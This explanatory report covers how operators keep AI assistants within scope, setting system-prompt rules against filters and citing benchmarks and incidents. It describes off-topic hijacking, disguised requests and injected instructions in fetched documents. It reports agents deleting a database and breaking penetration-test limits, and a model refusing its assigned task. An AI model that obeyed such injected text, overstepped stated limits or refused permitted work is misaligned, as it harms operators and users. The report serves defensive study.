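# Structural Limits and Written Instructions for Keeping AI Assistants Within Their Scope

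## What scope control is, and what makes a limit hard or soft

Scope control is the practice of keeping an AI assistant to the job a company deployed it to do. The assistant's scope is the set of questions and tasks it is meant to handle. A bank, for example, puts a chat assistant on its website to help customers with accounts, cards and loans. Most assistants of this kind run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such a model can discuss debit cards, but it can also write poems, debug software and do many other things the bank doesn't need. The company or developer that puts the model into a product and sets the assistant's scope is called the operator, and it is often not the firm that trained the model.

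An AI assistant can run on just a model and a system prompt, a text in which the operator tells the model its role and rules. The software joins the customer's question to the system prompt and passes both to the model, which writes an answer. An assistant may also have an input filter, which accepts or blocks the question before the model receives it, and an output check, which accepts or blocks the answer before the customer receives it.

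A scope rule can sit at any of these points. A rule in the system prompt is a soft instruction, which works only if the model follows it. A rule in the filter or output check is a structural limit, because that component enforces it whether or not the answering model complies. The difference matters because the operator's rules and the user's question both reach the model as text, so a user can try to get around the rules through what they write.

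### Why operators limit scope

One reason to limit an assistant's scope is cost, since the operator pays for the computing behind every answer, including those unrelated to its business. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that in 2026 developers found that Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering assistant, would answer complex coding questions and write Python code. One developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how the chat window exchanged messages with its servers and turned the assistant into a free general-purpose model that other software could call. Chipotle soon changed the product to block this. It is less clear how much money was at stake, and Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, told Gizmodo that the activity did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs.

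Safety is probably the stronger reason. A reporter for The Information, a technology news outlet, asked the website chatbot of Glean, an AI search startup, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20 people. The chatbot recommended two to three bottles and also answered requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got injured. The website chatbot of AutoRabit, which helps software developers manage application code, answered a question about psilocybin mushrooms by advising first-time users to take a smaller dose. Neither company is likely to have tested its chatbot on these subjects. Embarrassment is another reason. Sierra, a startup that supplies chatbot software, apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after a user got Gap's chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany.

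A narrow scope can also improve accuracy and reduce liability. An operator can test its assistant on the questions it expects and supply documents for answering them, so keeping the assistant to those topics keeps it close to material that somebody has checked. The operator also has fewer statements to answer for in court. Both benefits are easy to overstate, though, because an assistant can still give a wrong answer within its scope.

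### Two boundaries under one name

Research papers use "out of domain" and similar phrases for two different boundaries. The first is the boundary of the assignment, which the operator sets and can change, for example by deciding that a bank's assistant should also handle mortgages. The second is the boundary of the model's knowledge, which depends on what the training data covered and how thoroughly. Nobody knows exactly where that boundary lies, and an operator cannot move it by editing a rule.

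*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) studies scoping, which means getting a model to answer requests that belong to its deployment and refuse the rest. The paper treats refusal because the answer is unknown, or because the model has low confidence, as a separate line of research. In this report, a question is unfamiliar if the training data did not cover its answer, or covered it too thinly for the model to learn. A question is out of scope if it falls outside the model's assignment, whether or not the model could answer it.

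A question can fall on either side of each of the two boundaries, which gives four kinds of question. The table shows them for a bank's assistant whose model has no access to the bank's current documents.

| | The model can answer correctly | The question is unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **In scope** | "How does a credit card differ from a debit card?" The assistant should answer. | "What does this bank charge to wire money to Paraguay from a student account?" The assistant should look it up or say that it does not know. |
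| **Out of scope** | "Write a Python function that sorts a list of names." The assistant should refuse. | "Who won my village's chess tournament in 1987?" The assistant should refuse. |

A limit on topics applies to the bottom row, where it prevents some false answers, since a model that never receives the chess question cannot invent a winner. It does not help with the wire fee, which is the kind of question the bank installed the assistant to answer. The wire fee question is also an edge question, meaning that it closely resembles others the model can answer. The training data probably contained many fee schedules, so the model can easily produce a plausible figure even when it lacks the right one. Stating such a figure as fact is fabrication, which stems from how models learn. Declining because the answer is not known is abstention, which differs from declining because the topic is not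 allowed, even if the user sees the same sentence in both cases.

The two failures occur separately in real incidents. In March 2026 a user posted an exchange in which Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, answered a robotics modelling question about how to map sensory data into digital data. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* (2026) judged the formula in the answer correct, so the assistant did well at a task outside its scope. The outlet guessed that a term such as "tactile sensors" may have made the question look like a product inquiry.

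Sales assistants have also written code. In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at cars on the site of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville when he noticed a chat window "powered by ChatGPT". Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that he made the least car-related request he could think of and got a Python script. According to VentureBeat, which printed the request, he asked for a script to solve the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Business Insider did not report whether the script worked, but it was out of scope either way, because a car dealership has no use for a fluid simulation.

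The opposite failure led to a tribunal case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, bought two flights at full price and applied for the reduced rate within a week. The airline refused, following the rule on its page.

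British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal heard the claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Rivers (2024) found that the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", reasoning that the chatbot was part of the company's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

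A question to an airline about bereavement fares is clearly in scope, so a perfect topic filter would have let Moffatt's question through, though it would have stopped the Rufus answer. What went wrong inside the chatbot is unknown because Air Canada never told the tribunal how it worked. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the ruling, leaves open whether the chatbot used AI at all. The case is therefore good evidence about who pays for a wrong in-scope answer, but it doesn't show how language models come to give one.

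### Baracaldo's two axes

People who build scope limits often describe them as hard or soft. The most useful recent attempt to explain those terms is *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), which surveys how different communities write and enforce rules for AI applications. Baracaldo, a security researcher at IBM Research, defines a policy as a set of requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified them, and her examples include keeping an application on topic.

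Baracaldo classifies each policy by how it is defined and how it is enforced. Definitions range from strict to fuzzy. "Block messages that contain these words" is strict, while "prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy because people disagree about what falls under it. Enforcement ranges from soft to hard. Hard mechanisms are deterministic and often come with guarantees, as when a database server checks an account's permissions before it runs a command. Soft mechanisms rely on machine-learning models, so they succeed only with some probability. A word list is therefore hard, and a guardrail model trained to recognise hate speech is soft. Baracaldo considers each adequate for its own kind of policy and suggests running them together in some cases.

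Baracaldo objects to counting written instructions as enforcement where a hard mechanism is available, though not to using them as guidance for the model. Because language models follow instructions, operators can write any rule into a prompt and think they are enforcing it. She calls this "Pretty Please policy enforcement". One of her examples is a prompt for a model that routes requests to other models, which includes the rule never to share personal data. That rule depends entirely on the routing model's compliance. In another example, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Access control on the database could have enforced that rule, but somebody had relied on a request instead.

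She therefore recommends hard enforcement for strict definitions. For fuzzy definitions, soft enforcement may be the best anyone can do, and she puts preventing sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with its user) in this group. Between these two cases, she describes systems that break a complicated instruction into small steps and use software to verify each one.

Scope fits this scheme poorly because "stay on topic" is usually a fuzzy rule. The reporters who tested Rufus also got it to explain how two families of computer processor, x86 and ARM, differ in architecture, and presented this as a lapse. A reader objected in a comment that comparing two types of product is what a shopping assistant is for. Both readings seem defensible. An operator can avoid the fuzziness by replacing the topic with something a simple program can recognise, such as a list of banned words or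 a fixed menu of permitted questions. This makes the limit hard, but it now applies to words or menu items, which may not match the scope the operator had in mind.

### What "hard" can mean

Baracaldo's enforcement axis also combines several properties that don't always occur together. A learned topic classifier and a system prompt are both towards the soft end, but an operator choosing between them needs to know how differently they fail. It helps to ask three questions about any mechanism.

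Limits differ in whether the answering model decides what is allowed. In ordinary access-control software, one component intercepts each request, another looks up the policy and decides, and the requesting program has no part in the decision. A system prompt has no such separation, because the model that writes the answer also determines whether to write it. Baracaldo treats the place of enforcement as a third dimension of her framework, and argues that a model remains a single layer of defence however carefully its developers have trained it. She advises against using a model to guard itself.

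A chat model can refuse a question one day and answer the identical question the next, because it normally picks each word partly at random. Operators can reduce this randomness, but that doesn't help if the model then answers a forbidden question every time. Repeatability is mostly useful for testing and repair, because an engineer can reproduce a failure and confirm that a fix worked. Even a repeatable model may respond differently if one word of the question changes.

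A measured error rate is weaker than a proven bound on failure. Suppose a filter blocks all 300 off-topic questions in a test. If those questions are a random sample, we can be 95 per cent confident that the filter's true miss rate on such questions is below about 1 per cent. That guarantee no longer holds once users ask different questions from the ones in the test. Someone who writes a disguised question (an out-of-scope request reworded to look in scope) does this deliberately.

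| | Does the answering model decide? | Same input, same result? | Proven bound on failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Word list** | No | Yes | Yes for the listed words, none for the topic |
| **Learned topic classifier** | No | Yes, if its weights and cut-off stay fixed | None by default |
| **System prompt** | Yes | Usually not | None |

The word list has the best row, but that may be worth little. If the bank bars the word "Python" and every message passes through the list, no message containing that word will reach the model. The list would then block a customer disputing a card payment to a shop called Python Pets but allow a request to "write a script that sorts these names".

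The classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples to score how likely a question is to be on topic; the operator blocks everything below a chosen cut-off. With its weights and cut-off frozen it gives the same question the same score, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. That makes it deterministic in the plain sense of the word, although it belongs with the stochastic mechanisms in Baracaldo's scheme. Her placement is still reasonable, since nobody can list in advance the inputs on which it will err. But a classifier keeps working when a user has talked the answering model out of its instructions, and the soft label hides that advantage. (Some guardrails are themselves language models that generate a verdict in words. If they pick those words at random they lose the repeatability too.)

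### Counting the errors

Any scope control mechanism can make two kinds of error: declining in-scope questions, which is called over-refusal, and answering out-of-scope ones. The acceptance rate is the share of in-scope questions that the assistant answers, and the refusal rate is the share of out-of-scope questions that it declines. When every question is either answered or declined, the over-refusal rate is one minus the acceptance rate. Both rates are needed to judge a mechanism, because an assistant that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate but an acceptance rate of zero.

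Yunis and colleagues define the goal using two sets of requests, one that the model should accept and one that it should reject. They mark each response 0 for an answer and 1 for a rejection, so the ideal average is 0 on the first set and 1 on the second. They also score the quality of the answers to accepted requests, because teaching a model to refuse might make it worse at its actual work.

Most users of a bank's assistant ask about banking, so the same error rate affects far more legitimate questions than out-of-scope ones. If an assistant receives 10,000 questions, 200 of them out of scope, and it accepts 97 per cent of in-scope questions and refuses 95 per cent of the rest, it will wrongly answer 10 questions and turn away 294 legitimate ones. An operator that tightens the filter to catch the last 10 may well lose more in over-refusals than it gains.

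However, a few failures can be enough to make the news. Aharon Horwitz, chief executive of Fullpath, which supplied the Watsonville chatbot, put the number of attempts to make it say silly things at 3,000 and reported in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (2023) that 99 per cent of them failed. These are the vendor's own figures, published in the week of the incident, though Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused and kept to the subject of cars. If the figures are correct, about 30 attempts succeeded, which people could post as screenshots.

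None of these rates measures whether an answer is true. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt a wrong answer to an in-scope question, and that exchange would count towards a high acceptance rate. Conversely, if an assistant admits it does not know the wire fee to Paraguay, a careless test will record an over-refusal because the question was in scope. A test of scope therefore needs either in-scope questions that the assistant has the means to answer or a separate column for abstentions.

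## Scope written as an instruction in the system prompt

The easiest way to limit an assistant is to describe its scope in the system prompt. An operator can write the rule in ordinary language, change it quickly and reuse the same model for another job. A bank might tell the model to answer questions about accounts, cards and loans and to politely decline everything else.

The model receives this text and the whole conversation as one sequence, with special markers separating the operator's text from the user's and the model's. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything earlier in the sequence can affect each choice. The rule and the question therefore work the same way, by making some continuations more likely than others. If a customer asks for Python code, the bank's rule makes a refusal more likely, but the request makes code more likely, because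 training data contains many coding requests followed by code. The outcome depends on how much extra weight the model has learned to give to text in the operator's position.

### Training models to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models often gave the operator's text no more priority than text from users or outside parties. They proposed that the system prompt should outrank the user's messages, which should in turn outrank text that the model fetches with a tool, such as a web page. They then generated examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if conflicting ones were absent. The trained model resisted more attacks, including kinds that the training examples had left out.

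OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both let operators narrow a model's scope. OpenAI's Model Spec places a developer's instructions above a user's and below the company's own rules. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution allows operators to stop its model, Claude, from producing content unrelated to their core use. Under the constitution, Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with, even when it cannot say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

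Under the constitution, a prompt that only describes a job does not rule out other work. If the prompt is about customer service for a software product and a user asks a general coding question, Claude can usually help, because the operator would probably want it to. An operator that wants Claude to refuse in such cases should say so explicitly.

### When a user's request conflicts with the rule

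*IH-BENCHMARK*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tests how closely 32 model configurations follow the order of precedence. In the tests that set an operator against a user, the system prompt contains a rule and the user's message asks for something that would break it. The rules cover much more than topics. Some forbid a particular word, for example, and others forbid the use of a tool. A program checks the answers where it can, and a language model judges the rest using a written marking scheme.

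To find out whether stronger wording helps, McCauley and colleagues wrote 99 of these tests at three levels of strictness. The first level only states the rule. The second adds further instructions, such as to ignore attempts to override the rule. The third also adds a scripted refusal. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

| Model | Rule stated | Warnings added | Scripted refusal added |
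|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT 5.4** | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 70.1 | 88.6 | 41.1 |
| **Qwen 3 235B** | 33.1 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| **Mean of 32 configurations** | 78.3 | 93.2 | 85.0 |

The warnings helped considerably on average. The fall at the third level is harder to interpret, because a model passes there only if it keeps the rule and also gives the prescribed refusal, so a model that declines in its own words fails. DeepSeek V3.1 may therefore have kept obeying the rules without using the prescribed wording. Qwen 3 improved on the same tests. Operators who need a fixed refusal, perhaps because their software counts refusals by searching for that sentence, should test whether the model gives it separately from whether the model keeps the rule.

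Rules about topic and stance were the easiest group to keep. Models passed 93.8 per cent of these tests on average, and 97.1 per cent of those that confined the assistant to a permitted topic. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97.9 and 97.7 per cent of the group, but Qwen 3 passed only 72.6 per cent. By comparison, the average for a rule banning all use of tools was 53.2 per cent. The topic rules also caused little over-refusal, as models refused outright less than 1 per cent of the requests that were compatible with the rule.

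Many of the failures were partial. In the tests where the user asked about a forbidden topic, the judging model rated 3.7 per cent of answers as fully meeting the request and another 5.4 per cent as partly meeting it. An answer partly meets the request if, for example, it says the assistant can only discuss banking but then sketches how the Python function would work. A test that looks only for an apology would record that answer as a refusal.

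Most people who ask an off-topic question do not mention the rule, and may not know that there is one. McCauley and colleagues tested a similar case with indirect requests. If the rule forbids the word "example", the user asks for a couple of examples instead of asking the model to say the word. To refuse, the model has to recognise that an ordinary-looking task would break the rule. Across all kinds of rule, models passed 85.8 per cent of tests with direct requests and 83.1 per cent with indirect ones. The gap was larger for some models, such as Grok 4.20, which fell from 96.3 to 86.3 per cent.

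Average compliance was lower when the conflicting instruction was in an email or web page that the model had fetched with a tool (69.6 per cent) than when it came from the user (84.6 per cent). Operators can warn the model in the system prompt to distrust such text, but the benefit varies widely. A detailed warning raised compliance from 31.0 to 88.9 per cent for Grok 4.20, but only from 31.6 to 35.2 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. In these tests the fetched text conflicts with the user's task, so they are only indirect evidence about topic limits. They still matter to an operator whose assistant looks things up, because a scope rule that holds against users may not hold against a document.

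### Plain and disguised questions

The most thorough test of scope rules themselves, *OFFTOPICEVAL* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), is a year older. The team wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a travel booking assistant and a companion for medical patients. Each prompt sets out the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, how to resist manipulation and how to word a refusal, and ends with sample exchanges and a summary. The team tested the prompts on 20 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and six closed ones, available only through their developers' services.

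For each assistant, ChatGPT-5 drafted 50 in-scope questions and three people checked them. The out-of-scope questions were 3,351 short exam questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests in subjects such as anatomy, law and physics. A language model rewrote every exam question for each assistant to look like routine work in that assistant's field while keeping the same answer. This produced about 70,000 disguised questions. The open models took the whole test in English, Chinese and Hindi, and the closed models took it in English only.

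Lei and colleagues combine the results into one score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for in-scope questions and the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. The harmonic mean of two numbers is twice their product divided by their sum, and it is low if either number is low. GPT-5 accepted 99.05 per cent of in-scope questions and refused 98.38 per cent of the plain off-topic ones and 63.35 per cent of the disguised ones. Its average refusal rate is 80.865 per cent, and its score is 2 × 99.05 × 80.865 ÷ (99.05 + 80.865) = 89.04.

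The table shows this and other results in English, as percentages.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| **GPT-5** | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| **Mistral 24B** | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| **Qwen-3 235B** | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
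| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |

In the paper's comparison of twelve open models from six families, the models refused an average of about 70 per cent of plain questions and 26 per cent of disguised ones. Llama 3.3 was an extreme case and let through about 96 per cent of disguised questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead refused far more disguised questions than plain ones, perhaps because the rewritten versions looked suspicious.

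The single score can mislead an operator whose users are mostly honest. Suppose again that a bank's assistant receives 10,000 questions, with 200 out of scope and none disguised. At the rates in the table, Mistral would refuse about 2,600 legitimate questions. Qwen-3 would refuse about 93 and answer one or two off-topic questions. Mistral still has the higher score because disguised questions make up half of the refusal rate. For most banks, Qwen-3 would be the better choice.

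All twelve open models refused at least slightly more disguised questions in Hindi than in English, and Qwen-3 235B went from 28.70 to 61.57 per cent. The team had translated the English disguises, and some may have become less convincing on the way. Part of the increase is also plain over-refusal, as Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 73.14 to 48.95 per cent. (The separate rates are safer to use than the combined scores here. For Gemma-3 27B in Chinese, the paper's formula gives about 45, but the paper prints 22.26.)

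Reasoning had mixed effects in Lei and colleagues' tests, although they conclude that models which write out their reasoning before answering are easier to lead off topic. With reasoning switched on, Qwen-3 32B's refusals of plain questions fell from 96.52 to 37.91 per cent. But Qwen-3 30B's refusals rose from 81.89 to 99.52 per cent on plain questions and from 23.95 to 93.10 per cent on disguised ones, and the 4B model also improved. The team used separate reasoning versions only for the 30B and 4B models, so the difference may come from how Qwen trained them.

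Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that gives even a harmless off-topic answer has "fundamentally lost control", and that this failure points to a risk of costly incidents like Air Canada's. The example doesn't fit well, because Moffatt's question was in scope. Accuracy is a more direct concern. When Lei and colleagues gave five open models the bank helper's versions of the exam questions, the models got 12 to 14 percentage points fewer right than with the originals. An assistant that answers a disguised off-topic question is therefore also more likely to get it wrong.

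Newer models have superseded every model in the table, so the rates describe 2025. The results from McCauley and colleagues, which include models from 2026, are encouraging about plain topic rules. But their indirect requests are much simpler than these disguises, so the results cannot show whether the gap has closed. A high score is also no guarantee, since Lei and colleagues got a coding question past versions of both Claude Opus and ChatGPT-5 by disguising it further, using a method they withheld.

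### What to put in the prompt

Qwen-3 235B refused nearly every plain off-topic question from Lei and colleagues but followed only 72.6 per cent of the topic and stance rules in the tests by McCauley and colleagues. The two teams may have used different releases of the model, but their prompts also differed. Lei and colleagues wrote a page or more for each assistant, whereas many of the rules from McCauley and colleagues came with a one-line description of the assistant.

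The length and content of the prompt seem to matter. Lei and colleagues divided their prompts into eight parts and added them one at a time. With only the first part, which introduces the assistant and its purpose, Llama 3.3 refused 18.38 per cent of plain off-topic questions. With four parts it refused 32.55 per cent. Adding the fifth, which in the published prompts contains the rules for resisting manipulation, raised this to 73.45 per cent. Refusals peaked at 84.64 per cent with six parts and fell to 70.69 per cent with all eight. Llama 3.3 never refused more than 5 per cent of disguised off-topic questions, however many parts the prompt had.

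Lei and colleagues say that longer prompts had little effect on in-scope questions. In their figures, this holds for Llama 3.3, which accepted 99.52 per cent of these questions with the shortest prompt and 96.29 per cent with the longest, but Mistral 24B fell from 90.57 to 71.73 per cent. The additions that made Mistral refuse disguised questions also made it refuse more in-scope questions from customers.

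Models from different developers also vary in how much a change of prompt affects them. *RefusalBench* (2026) put biology research questions to five models under four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. These numbers do not carry over to topic limits, because the study did not test scope, but they are still a good reason for an operator to repeat its tests whenever it moves a prompt to another model.

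### Earlier answers and late reminders

The model receives the whole conversation each time it replies, so an off-topic answer becomes part of the text that shapes the next one. Lei and colleagues tested this with their human resources assistant. They began each conversation with a disguised question that the model had previously answered, then asked another off-topic question. Llama 3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.60 to 52.99 per cent for plain off-topic questions and from 68.92 to 2.79 per cent for disguised ones. Mistral 24B still refused almost all plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.92 to 29.17 per cent.

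The experiment was small, with five open models and one assistant. That assistant was also atypical, since Llama 3.3 refused only 4.21 per cent of disguised questions across all 21 assistants. But the direction was the same for all five models on disguised questions, so single-question tests can overstate how well a rule holds in conversation.

The rule comes at the start of the text and the user's question at the end, right before the answer. Lei and colleagues suspected that the question weakens the rule's effect, so they had the software add a reminder after the question. One version is an instruction to disregard the text above and return to the system prompt. Another is an instruction to restate the question in its shortest form, which tends to remove any disguise. The table shows the effect of the system prompt reminder in English.

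| Model | In-scope accepted, before | After | Disguised refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 99.62 | 98.29 | 4.21 | 85.43 |
| **Qwen-3 30B** | 84.57 | 86.19 | 23.95 | 96.80 |
| **GPT-5** | 99.05 | 98.19 | 63.35 | 73.36 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 96.67 | 56.57 | 37.32 | 93.81 |
| **Gemma-3 27B** | 73.71 | 37.14 | 18.21 | 69.30 |

A system prompt reminder of only a sentence or two raised Llama 3.3's overall score by 41 points. GPT-5 gained 2.85 points from the reminder and 3.13 from restating the question. With the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began to refuse more than four in ten in-scope questions, and its score fell by 8.46 points. Restating the question worked better for this model, raising its refusals of disguised questions to 70.56 per cent while it still accepted 81.93 per cent of in-scope ones. The reminder's effect can also depend on language.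 Mistral 24B accepted slightly more in-scope questions with it in English, but in Hindi its acceptance rate dropped from 66.57 to 18.57 per cent.

The reminder may work by bringing the rule closer to the answer, but this is uncertain. Both versions also tell the model to begin with a yes or no on whether it will respond, and making that decision first may account for some of the gain. An operator can easily try either reminder, as long as it measures acceptance in every language its customers use.

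### Written limits on what an agent may do

Operators also use written instructions to limit the actions of agents, which are models that pursue a goal by issuing commands to other software. An agent that exceeds its scope may do damage before anyone reads its answer. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses. The contract for such a test specifies which systems and actions are off limits.

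The team built 30 tasks in which the agent can reach its goal only by breaking the stated limit. In one of them, the agent has an ordinary employee's account on a helpdesk system and must check whether that account can read a code in a restricted ticket. The instructions forbid changing who owns a ticket. Normal access fails, but a hidden function lets the employee reassign the ticket to themselves and read the code. Some agents discovered the function and correctly stopped there, while others used it. No user tries to talk the agent out of the rule in these tests, so the pressure to break it comes entirely from the goal.

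Caldwell and colleagues ran eight models on every task, first without a limit, to measure ability, and then with one. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81.1 per cent of the tasks without a limit and stayed within the limit in 70.0 per cent of the runs that had one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was nearly as able, at 71.1 per cent, but stayed within the limit in only 34.4 per cent. Trinity Large Thinking stayed within the limit most often, in 86.7 per cent of runs, but completed just 12.2 per cent of the tasks without a limit. In some runs it may have stayed within the limit only because it could not get far enough to cross it.

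A check of the final result would have missed most of the violations. In 227 of the 1,440 limited runs, the agent submitted a code it could only have obtained by breaking the rule. A judging model that read the full record of each remaining run found 331 more violations. In 46 of these, the agent had obtained the code but not submitted it. The judging model was somewhat too strict. An expert reviewed 50 of the runs it had flagged and found 36 real violations, so the true rates of adherence are probably a little higher than reported.

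These rates come from tasks that all force a choice between the goal and the limit. Agents would presumably break the rule less often in ordinary work, which usually offers a permitted route. But every model tested broke the rule in more than a tenth of runs, so the written instruction is a poor safeguard against irreversible actions. Removing the account's permission to reassign tickets would enforce the same rule in code.

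More formal wording did not consistently reduce violations. Each limit was written in two versions, a casual message and a formal brief with headings for what was in and out of scope. Across the eight models, violation rates for the two versions differed by 0.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 violated the casual version 11.1 points more often than the formal one, but other models violated the formal version more often, and 30 tasks are too few to show whether the wording matters for any single model.

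### Refusing the assigned task

A model can also refuse the work its prompt assigns. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an incidental example of this. The benchmark, which shares its name with the one for security agents, tests whether models know which social norms apply everywhere and which belong to one culture. In one task, the prompt makes the model a cultural knowledge evaluator and asks whether a statement about a social norm is accurate. Each of the 5,671 statements contains a deliberate error. A second model classifies the answers as appropriate, harmful or evasive, where evasive means avoiding a clear judgement.

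Claude Haiku 4.5 gave evasive answers 19.8 per cent of the time, while none of the other 20 models exceeded 0.9 per cent. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing the task. These refusals count as over-refusal because the task consisted entirely of judging such statements. The refusals also gave Haiku the lowest rate of harmful answers of all 21 models, 25.4 per cent, because an answer that makes no judgement cannot endorse an error. Liang and colleagues therefore excluded Haiku when they named the safest model. Haiku's rate of appropriate answers, 54.8 per cent, was the fourth lowest.

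## Scope trained into the model's weights

An operator can also change the model itself. A language model's response to a text depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Further training, called fine-tuning, can adjust the weights until the model refuses off-topic requests. The scope rule then no longer needs to be in the text, so it doesn't have to compete with the user's message. But the model that answers still determines whether to answer, so fine-tuning lies between a soft instruction and a structural limit. Off-topic requests can still get through if they differ too much from the training examples.

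The broadest comparison of training methods is by Yunis and colleagues, who did the work at IBM and first posted it in October 2024. For every method, they kept a short scope instruction in the system prompt during both training and testing. Their results therefore show what training adds to such an instruction, but not how well training works without one.

### How each method works

All the methods train the model on examples of requests to accept and requests to reject. A bank's assistant, for example, might be trained to accept questions about cards and reject requests for poems or code.

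Supervised fine-tuning pairs each request with the answer the model should give and trains the model to make that answer more probable. Yunis and colleagues used the dataset's correct answer for accepted requests and always used "I cannot answer that" for rejected ones. For this and the other methods that change the model, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

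Preference training instead compares two answers to the same request and marks one as better. This study uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), with a correct answer and a refusal in each pair. The correct answer is preferred for accepted requests and the refusal for rejected ones. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

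The third method, Circuit Breakers, comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, who designed it to stop harmful answers. It works on activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes a text. Let r(x) stand for the original model's activations at chosen layers for a request x, and r′(x) for those of the model in training. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which here has two parts. The part for accepted requests is

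K = ‖r′(x) − r(x)‖²

This is the squared distance between the old and new activations. It is zero if nothing has changed, so it preserves the way the model handles accepted requests. The part for rejected requests is

B = max(0, cos(r′(x), r(x)))

The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. B therefore starts at 1, and training lowers it by turning the activations away from their original direction. The maximum with 0 keeps B from falling further once they turn past a right angle. The total loss is a(t)K + b(t)B, where the weights a and b depend on the training step t. In the version by Zou and colleagues, b falls steadily from its full value to half that value, while a rises from zero to the same level. Early training therefore mostly disrupts rejected requests, and later training also protects accepted ones.

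Circuit Breakers training does not specify what the model should write instead of an answer, so the model often produces incoherent text. Yunis and colleagues used the method to limit a model to sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), then asked it for a letter to its younger self. The model produced little except "TV" over and over. The team counted such repetition as a refusal, which is reasonable for measuring scope, but a bank could not show that text to a customer. The bank would also need an output check, which is software that detects the incoherent text and replaces it with a polite message.

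Yunis and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations without changing its weights. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the words of the request and scaled the average to a fixed length. They then joined the averages and passed them to a small neural network that accepts or rejects the request. The probe is a type of filter, since a separate component makes the decision, but unlike an ordinary filter, it can run only after the main model has processed the request.

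### Requests unlike the training examples

No operator can collect examples of everything its customers might ask, so the most useful test is how often a trained model refuses kinds of task that were absent from its training. Yunis and colleagues took their requests from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks, and added school maths problems and general requests such as writing a recipe. They normally trained on 2,048 prompts to accept and 2,048 to reject, then tested each kind of task on 256 held-out prompts.

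The main comparison used Mistral, Granite and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. The team could restrict all three to sentiment analysis, though the best method varied by model.

They then tested Mistral 7B with several kinds of accepted task. In the first setting, the model had to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising and writing dialogue, and reject maths problems and requests to work out the result of a described program. The second setting swapped the two groups. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused.

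| Method | Language accepted: in-scope refused | Language accepted: unseen kinds refused | Maths and programs accepted: in-scope refused | Maths and programs accepted: unseen kinds refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System prompt only** | 10 | 42 | 16 | 28 |
| **Supervised fine-tuning** | 1 | 28 | 0 | 52 |
| **DPO** | 1 | 54 | 1 | 78 |
| **Circuit Breakers** | 10 | 79 | 16 | 96 |
| **Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers** | 7 | 54 | 26 | 64 |
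| **Probe** | 19 | 91 | 4 | 93 |

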